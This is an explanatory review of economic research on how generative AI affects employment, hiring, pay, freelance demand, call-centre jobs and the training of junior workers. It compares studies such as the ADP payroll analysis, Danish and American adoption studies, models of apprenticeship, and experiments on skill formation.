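The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and jobs exposed to AI, and its total employment grew twice as fast as the country's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero.

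| Sector | Gap in ADP data | Gap in national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |

The two sources show similar results for professional services, information and finance, which employ many of the skilled workers in this debate. But these industries account for 34% of young workers in the ADP sample and only 22% in the survey, so the ADP sample overrepresents them. The sources differ most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain some of that difference, and without the weights the overall gap in the survey is 4.7 points instead of 2.2.

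Some young people who would once have joined an ADP client may also have found similar work at a hospital or small company outside the sample, and they would count as a loss in the payroll data despite having jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used another national survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to other groups in the summer of 2026.

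The payroll figures therefore describe employment in offices and financial firms reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of how many jobs young Americans have lost overall.

### From 13% to 19%

The study's headline figure has risen with each major version, but the method changed as well.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Comparison within firms |
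| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Comparison within firms |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Growth of exposed jobs compared directly with growth of other jobs |

The earlier versions compared changes in exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month, so a firm cutting recruitment for every kind of job because borrowing had become expensive would not affect the result. The August 2026 version compares total growth in the two sets of jobs and needs no statistical model. By this method the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so the like-for-like increase to 19% is smaller than the headlines imply.

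The older method now gives a smaller estimate for the most exposed group. In August 2025 it showed a fall of 11.7 log points relative to the least exposed group. (For small changes, a log point is roughly one percent.) With the same rules for selecting firms, the data to June 2026 show a fall of 5.3, which could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the difference to a better match between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores, and to the filling in of missing occupations. The estimated fall for group 4 is now 12.8 log points, up from 10.5. With looser rules that include more small firms, the falls are 6.8 for the most exposed group and 11.3 for group 4, both statistically significant.

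The headline estimate rose, while the estimate that best removes other influences on firms fell by half for the most exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) disclosed this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and wrote that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far it applies outside the sample. The comparison within firms can also miss some effects of AI. If a call-centre company lost its customers to chatbots and shrank in every department, the method would attribute the decline to the company's own circumstances.

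### Figures since June 2026

Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a fall. Employment of young people in the least exposed jobs was flat. Across all ages, employment in highly exposed jobs grew by 0.1% in the year to July, after falling by 0.2% in the year to June.

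The Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated its dashboard on 21 October 2026. Young workers' employment is still falling or growing more slowly in occupations with a higher automation share, and it still has no clear relationship with the augmentation share.

The dashboard also gives separate growth rates for young men and women, which suggest that the gap may be widening more slowly than before for women.

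| Yearly change in employment, ages 22–25 | Since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed jobs | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed jobs | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed jobs | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed jobs | +2.7% | +1.1% |

For women, the difference in employment growth between exposed jobs and the least exposed jobs was 5.8 points a year over the whole period but only 1.8 points in the past year. Their employment fell faster than before in exposed jobs, but it also began falling in the least exposed ones. AI probably did not cause the second decline, unless women who can't find office work are competing for those jobs and employers are not adding jobs for them. The least exposed fifth of occupations has only 6.4% of the workers in the sample, so one unusual year in a few occupations could also have caused the decline there.

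## Other evidence on hiring, pay and freelance work

The ADP payroll records show that young people lost ground in jobs exposed to AI, but not whether their employers were using it. Researchers in Denmark and the United States have identified workplaces that adopted AI and compared them with those that did not. Others have used government wage records, national surveys and freelance websites, which have different weaknesses from the ADP sample.

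### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers about AI. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, legal professionals and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. The researchers linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

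About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and 6% said their employer forbade it. Where employers took no initiative, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had tried one, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

After ChatGPT's release, pay grew at the same rate for chatbot users and similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved an hour a day. Nearly 98% of users said that AI had not affected their earnings. Users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it did not, but these gaps already existed before ChatGPT.

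Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs, and that share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. The estimates rule out that a workplace's encouragement lowered the share by more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, this encouragement can explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the decline.

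The test of the early-career share is more informative here than the test of total hours. If early-career jobs fell by 12%, a workplace where they made up 8% of jobs would shrink by only 1%, which is within the 2% margin. But the early-career share would fall by about 0.9 percentage points, which the Danish estimates exclude.

The survey also covered new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo expect to raise demand for labour. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers took no initiative, and about 17% where they did. The new tasks were mostly producing content with AI, checking its output and fitting it into the workplace. People who did them earned no more than before. Some new tasks probably don't augment workers. Teachers, for example, often reported having to detect homework written by AI.

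Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially IT support and, to some extent, office work. There was no such pattern in teaching or accountancy, which require years of prior education. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may have let them into work that used to require more expertise, as Agrawal and his co-authors predicted for nurses. But newcomers may also have more use for a chatbot, and people often change occupation for better pay. A comparison with people who switched without using AI would be more informative.

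### American firms that hired AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, also compared adopters with other firms and found a clear fall in junior jobs. They used nearly 200 million job adverts and the online professional profiles of about 65 million workers at 281,111 American firms, with records from 2015 to early 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. The 10,433 adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

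In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment continued its earlier upward trend. When the researchers instead measured time from each firm's first integrator advert, the fall in junior jobs was 8% after eight quarters. The decline came from reduced hiring, and juniors already at these firms became less likely to leave.

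Hosseini and Lichtinger then checked whether AI was taking over junior work. They matched 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms to O*NET tasks and compared adverts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Adopters removed exposed tasks from junior adverts more than other firms did, with a difference of 15 to 17 points between the least and most exposed tasks. The estimate for juniors is only marginally significant, but senior adverts did not change in a similar way. Senior tasks also did not move into junior jobs, which might have happened if AI had made juniors capable of more.

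The researchers also used Anthropic's labels for 387 occupations. More than half of the classified conversations in typically junior occupations were automation, compared with 40% in typically senior ones. Because the labels describe tasks rather than users, a partner who hands document review to Claude adds to the automation share of a junior lawyer's task.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which novices gained most from AI. Suppose ten juniors at a firm do 100 tasks a week. AI takes over 30 of them and makes juniors 25% faster at the rest, so each can do 12.5 tasks instead of 10. The firm then needs only 5.6 juniors for the remaining 70 tasks. If juniors also took over 20 tasks from senior staff, the firm would need 7.2. An experiment on a fixed group of juniors would measure only the 25% gain.

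The main weakness of Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is that AI adopters are unusual firms. They average about 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and half are in information or professional services. The researchers controlled for industry and found no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates.

The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. In that case, part of the decline could reverse if AI does less than managers expected.

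### Wage records and surveys

American employers report wages every quarter to state agencies. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the agencies pass these records to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers. The data cover employers whether or not they use ADP for payroll.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, grouped jobs by industry and state and ranked the groups by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. The fall was mainly due to reduced hiring. Earnings growth also slowed slightly.

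The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate produces fewer hires when a firm employs fewer young workers. A firm with 100 young workers that hires 10 a quarter has a hiring rate of 10%. If the group shrinks to 88 and hiring falls to 8.8 a quarter, the rate is still 10%, but the firm hires 12% fewer people.

Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring. Some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Because the data classify people by industry, a bank's programmers and cashiers are in the same group, and the records don't distinguish automation from augmentation.

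Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, tried to include the distinction between augmentation and automation in their measure of exposure. *Labor market impacts of AI* combines β with records of how people use Claude, and gives augmentative use half the weight of automated use. This weighting assumes that augmentative use is half as threatening to jobs, so the score cannot be used to test whether the two affect jobs differently.

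The economists found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Hiring of young people into those occupations fell by about 14% in relative terms, though the estimate is barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen other careers, and survey errors could also have contributed to the drop. In national survey data, the Dallas Fed also found little sign of widespread disruption but some decline in employment among people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations.

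Bouke Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) compared British firms and occupations with more and less exposure to AI from 2021 to 2025. Highly exposed firms reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. The effects were in better-paid parts of the labour market, which suggests that AI may narrow wage inequality. It could do so by reducing opportunities in well-paid work, without raising the pay of low earners. Marguerit's study of earlier AI in the United States suggested instead that AI widened wage inequality.

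A study of Sweden by Lodefalk and co-authors, which Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of people over 50 rose slightly.

### Freelancers

Demand for freelancers can change faster than employment, because a client who no longer needs a writer can stop advertising jobs. Each advert usually covers one piece of work, so freelance websites are a good place to look for effects on single tasks.

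Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted adverts on a large freelance platform into 116 groups of similar skills and had GPT-4o label each group as replaceable by language models, complemented by them or unaffected. After ChatGPT's release, demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation was 20 to 50% below the level expected from earlier trends. The fall was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand grew only in the other two categories.

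This study is close to a direct test of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's forecast, since it sorted skills by what AI can do and then measured demand. The evidence of substitution is much clearer than the evidence of complementarity. Demand for machine learning programming grew by 24% and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, but results for the other complementary skills were mixed. Both growing skills involve building AI systems, so their growth does not show that AI makes an accountant or an illustrator more valuable. Demand for novices generally fell even where AI complemented the skill.

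In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and Reshef describe their study with Luofeng Zhou, which compared freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to the AI tools released in 2022. The more exposed freelancers' contracts fell by about 2% and their earnings by about 5%. Highly rated freelancers lost more than others.

This contrasts with the payroll studies, in which experienced workers kept their jobs. One possible reason is that clients pay highly rated freelancers extra for quality. Suppose a client used to pay $500 for excellent copy because the $200 version was clumsy. If AI makes the $200 version good enough, the better writer loses the work. A senior employee also does other work, such as supervising staff and dealing with clients, so better drafts from colleagues are less of a threat. The study was not designed to test this explanation.

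The 2 to 5% losses are much smaller than the 20 to 50% that Teutloff and colleagues found. Averages over broad occupations include many kinds of work that AI does badly, and individual freelancers can switch to other work when demand for one kind falls. Xinrong Zhu and co-authors also studied falling freelance demand, and Workplace Insight's *GenAI is already driving down demand for freelancers* reports that the long-run effect remains unclear, a caution that applies to all three studies.

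### Fewer call-centre workers, each solving more problems

The customer support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's experiment solved 15% more problems an hour with AI. Worldwide, however, call centre employment is falling. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that it was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009 that the company examined, only the last eight ended with lower headcount than a year earlier.

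Both findings can be true. The 100 agents in the earlier example solved 197 problems an hour without the tool. With 5.3% fewer agents, each solving 2.27 problems an hour, the total would be 215, so the industry would be handling 9% more problems with fewer people. By Bessen's rule, this would imply a demand elasticity of about 0.6, assuming that AI caused the whole decline in agents, every centre had the same gain and customers received the full saving.

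Those are strong assumptions. Some companies use chatbots that answer customers without a human agent, which would cut jobs even if the remaining agents were no faster. The call-centre operator TP aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting, and the chief executive of TaskUs said AI agents could lower customer support costs by 25 to 50%. The headcount data cannot separate these savings from gains in human agents' productivity, or from causes unrelated to AI.

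The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT's release, and has since stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has grown. Half of the call-centre workers there who change jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher.

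The Philippines, where most of the agents in the experiment worked, seems to be an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The total includes business services other than call centres, so it is not directly comparable with Revelio's count.

AI may also be moving work between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of a barrier. If AI helps agents in Manila write better replies, an American company may close a call centre in Ohio and expand in the Philippines. AI would then augment the agents in Manila while those in Ohio lost their jobs.

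### Why the studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard's result is good evidence that using chatbots did not reduce junior jobs at the workplaces concerned, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect on junior jobs. Firms may hire fewer juniors because managers expect AI to do their work, whether or not the firm has adopted it, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipatory hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline. If every software firm halved its junior recruitment for this reason but only half had adopted AI, comparing adopters with non-adopters would show no effect. Comparing programmers with nurses would show a large one, but it would also include the effects of anything else that hurt software firms in those years.

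This does not explain why the two studies of adopters disagree, which define adoption very differently. Encouraging people to use a chatbot is easy, and 43% of Danish workplaces did so, while only 3.7% of the American firms had advertised for an integrator. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts capture the use of tools that need no specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2022 workers at adopters mentioned generative AI much more often when describing their own jobs, which suggests that the adverts do reflect some real use.

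The studies also define junior workers differently. Early-career workers made up about 8% of the Danish jobs, while entry-level and junior staff made up 41% of employment at the American adopters. The American category includes many people well past their first job.

Hiring can fall without a rise in unemployment. A programmer who loses a job usually becomes unemployed, but a student who never gets a programming job may take other work or stay at university. Massenkoff and McCrory's findings of no rise in unemployment and a possible fall in young people's hiring are therefore compatible.

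Pay can also move differently from employment. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in more exposed occupations while unemployment hardly changed. Average pay can rise just because firms hire fewer juniors. Estimates using data up to June 2026 show that starting pay fell in exposed occupations relative to others, even after accounting for changes in who holds the jobs.

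Results can depend as much on the choice of exposure score as on the data. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment using five scores and found significant differences with only two, and those differences were fairly small.

Most of these studies also end before AI agents became common. The Danish records stop in December 2024 and the American profiles in early 2025, so a finding that chatbots had little effect may not hold for systems that can work alone for hours.

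| Study | How it separates automation from augmentation | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Does not; measures chatbot use and new tasks | Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, to 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Tasks dropped from adverts; Anthropic's labels by seniority | Juniors at 10,433 American adopters | Employment down about 9%; no break in trend for seniors |
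| Tucker | Does not; uses exposure | Americans aged 22–24 in the most exposed industries | Employment down 12% |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Gives augmentative use half weight | Workers in exposed American occupations | No effect on unemployment; young people's hiring down 14%, barely significant |
| Klein Teeselink | Does not; uses exposure | British firms, 2021–2025 | Fewer jobs at exposed firms, mainly junior ones |
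| Teutloff and colleagues | GPT-4o labels skills as replaceable, complementary or unaffected | Freelance job adverts | Demand down 20–50% for replaceable skills; mixed for complementary ones |
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou (Brookings) | Does not; uses exposure | Freelancers in exposed occupations | Contracts down 2%, earnings down 5%; highly rated freelancers lost more |
| Revelio Labs | Does not; counts jobs | Call-centre workers worldwide | Employment 5.3% below its 2023 peak |

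## What happens to learning when AI does junior work

The same AI tool can make a senior lawyer more productive and remove the firm's reason to hire a junior one. If firms take on fewer beginners, as payroll records suggest they have since 2022 in jobs exposed to AI, the profession may have fewer senior lawyers in fifteen years. How serious this is depends on why firms train people, and on whether people who learn with AI are less able when they work without it.

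### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker concluded that firms will not pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because the people they train can leave for a competitor. Graduates rarely have the money to buy the training themselves, and banks are reluctant to lend it because they can't repossess knowledge if the borrower defaults. So juniors work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics gives the example of a law firm that can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, enough to cover the associate's salary while they learn.

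If AI reviews the contracts in minutes, the associate has little work left to offer in exchange for training. The partners are better off for now, and each firm can hope to recruit experienced lawyers from its competitors, but that works only while some firms keep training junior ones.

### When a trainee still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, modeled how fast a firm would teach trainees who work in return for knowledge and can leave at any time with what they have learned. The firm holds some knowledge back to keep them, but trainees who know too little produce little. In the model, the most profitable plan is to teach a novice enough for free to produce about 37% (1/e) of an expert's output, then teach the rest in return for work.

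Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the effect of AI on training. In their model, a firm has no use for a trainee who knows less than the AI, but AI may also make fully trained experts more productive. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below e, the firm has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and hiring may stop altogether.

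Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year, hiring and teaching a trainee costs $600,000 in all, and the interest rate is 10%. Trainees stay only if their output grows by about 10% a year, since otherwise they would do better to leave and use what they already know. In today's money, each year of training is worth the same to the firm as the first, so a trainee's total value is their first-year output times the number of years of training.

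| | Expert's yearly output | AI's output alone | Ratio | Trainee's starting output | Years of training | Value to the firm | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $300,000 | none | none | $110,000 | 10 | $1.10m | +$0.50m |
| AI does the simplest work | $300,000 | $150,000 | 2 | $150,000 | 6.9 | $1.04m | +$0.44m |
| AI does most of the work | $300,000 | $240,000 | 1.25 | $240,000 | 2.2 | $0.54m | −$0.06m |
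| The same AI triples the expert's output | $900,000 | $240,000 | 3.75 | $331,000 | 10 | $3.31m | +$2.71m |

In the third row, the firm stops hiring even though its trainees would start out more than twice as productive as those in the first row, because they would have so little left to learn that they would leave after two years. Reaching the threshold of e guarantees that a trainee is profitable, but the second row shows that a trainee can also be profitable at a lower ratio. The figures overstate what trainees contribute because they include work that the AI could have done alone.

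On this account, AI encourages firms to train people when it makes experts more productive, and threatens training when it automates the work that juniors do. One tool often does both, and Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management describes this as a race between the two effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). To see which effect is stronger, a firm would have to compare what its experts produce with AI to what the AI produces alone.

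### Learning from a worse mentor

Training could get worse even if every junior found a job. In the model Ide (2025) sets out in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices learn unwritten knowledge by working beside an expert and become as good as that expert. Each leading expert teaches more than one novice, so the best methods spread with every generation. If machines take over some of the novices' tasks, leading experts need fewer novices. The rest work for less skilled experts and later become weaker mentors themselves.

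In Ide's numerical example, an expert needs 1.7 novices before an improvement in automation and 1.2 after it. By the formulas in the paper, output immediately jumps by 68%, because machines do the work better and more experts can start producing with the displaced novices. But growth per generation falls from 30% to about 10%, and by the third generation output is slightly below what it would have been without the improvement.

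Whether automation speeds up or slows down growth depends on how experts use the time they save. If it lets the best ones run many more projects, they may take on more novices, and growth speeds up. New tasks for people also speed up growth. Ide cites evidence that mentors matter, including research at a Fortune 500 company where young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But the evidence that AI is sending graduates to weaker firms is so far anecdotal.

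A third model does not rely on poaching or a shortage of good mentors. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, assume that workers can borrow freely and that markets work well. Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, so more of a career's pay comes later. Suppose juniors earn $40 an hour and seniors $60. If cheaper machines then push junior pay down to $36, the model's formulas imply that senior pay rises to about $64. The total barely changes, but a young person who would rather have the money sooner may choose a different career.

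Output falls if the machines are only just good enough to adopt, as with Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" technologies, and rises if they are much better. People who are already senior gain either way, since they receive the higher senior pay without having worked for the lower junior pay. Asriyan and his co-authors also found that US industries where robots and software mainly took over junior tasks later lost more jobs than other industries. That supports the mechanism, though it concerns earlier technology.

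### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

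*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several weaknesses that critics have found in this before-and-after comparison. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths clearly fell, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

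*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
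| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. The trial weakens the Polish result but doesn't overturn it, because the trial's margin of error is wide enough that the experienced doctors' rate could have dropped to about 23%. In addition, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

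### Do beginners learn less?

A trainee who relies on AI from the start may never acquire the skill, a problem medical educators call "never-skilling", according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library. Most had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

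Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. This is a concern for firms that expect staff to check what AI writes.

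Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
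| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The last three groups did about as well as people without AI. The two people in the bottom row delegated as much of the writing as those in the top row, but then worked to understand the result. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so more diligent people may have used the AI differently. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents needing fewer instructions will harm learning more.

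*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues that found a similar pattern among about 1,000 school mathematics students. Those with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

### When learning with AI lasts

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin with the same AI model and 35-minute limit. They asked 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. All students took both tests without AI.

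Contractor and Reyes also sorted the AI users by their conversation logs. About 61% worked with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% had it write for them. Most of the others did both. People who only had it write submitted better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI.

Differences in instructions and pay may explain why the two experiments disagree. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, while Contractor and Reyes told students to learn and paid them according to their results. A junior lawyer with a deadline probably works under conditions closer to the programmers'.

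There is some evidence of lasting gains at work. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support agents worked faster during outages of their AI tool than they had before they started using it, especially if they had used it for longer and followed its suggestions closely. The tool may have taught them what a good colleague would have. Outages are brief, however, and provide little evidence about what happens after years of use.

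Results for lawyers are mixed. Contractor and Reyes report that in a trial by Autor and colleagues, using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of juniors. If this holds more widely, people who already know enough to judge AI's drafts would learn the most from it. But the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that in a trial with law students, those who used AI at an early stage of a legal problem did better later without it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) notes that the students' tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

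### Where would people learn instead?

When Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised people in 2014 to develop abilities that complement machines, they assumed there would be somewhere to learn them. For example, a doctor learns from seeing patients, usually as a junior, to notice when one is holding something back. If machines handle the simple cases, the advice becomes more important but harder to follow. McAfee now sees this problem too, and has recently warned about the "apprenticeship ladder."

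One optimistic view is that people can be trained in other ways. Rayo would like universities to train students until they are worth more than the AI on their first day of work. Singapore's government refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and Garicano suggests that competing firms could share training costs. AI can also do some of the teaching. In one trial that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes, students with a carefully designed AI tutor learned more in less time than classmates in an active-learning class, although the researchers tested them only immediately afterwards.

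These replies are plausible for knowledge that a course can teach. They are less convincing for judgement, though the support agents' experience suggests that AI can pass on some of that too. Firms also have little reason to pay for AI tutors if the graduates can leave, which is the problem Becker described.

Several kinds of data would help settle the matter. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving an AI tool to teams in random order and regularly testing how well they work without it. Some randomly chosen teams would also get extra training to replace the lost practice. If their skills held up while other teams' declined, training could make up for the loss. To test Ide's model, researchers would need to follow juniors from one employer to the next and record how good their mentors were.

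Payroll records could eventually show whether people who missed out on an entry-level job found another way into the occupation. If they did, they should appear in experienced positions at about the usual rate in the early 2030s. Otherwise, mid-career staff should be scarce and firms should have to pay them more. It is too early to tell, because Americans who were 22 to 25 when hiring slowed in 2023 are still in their twenties.
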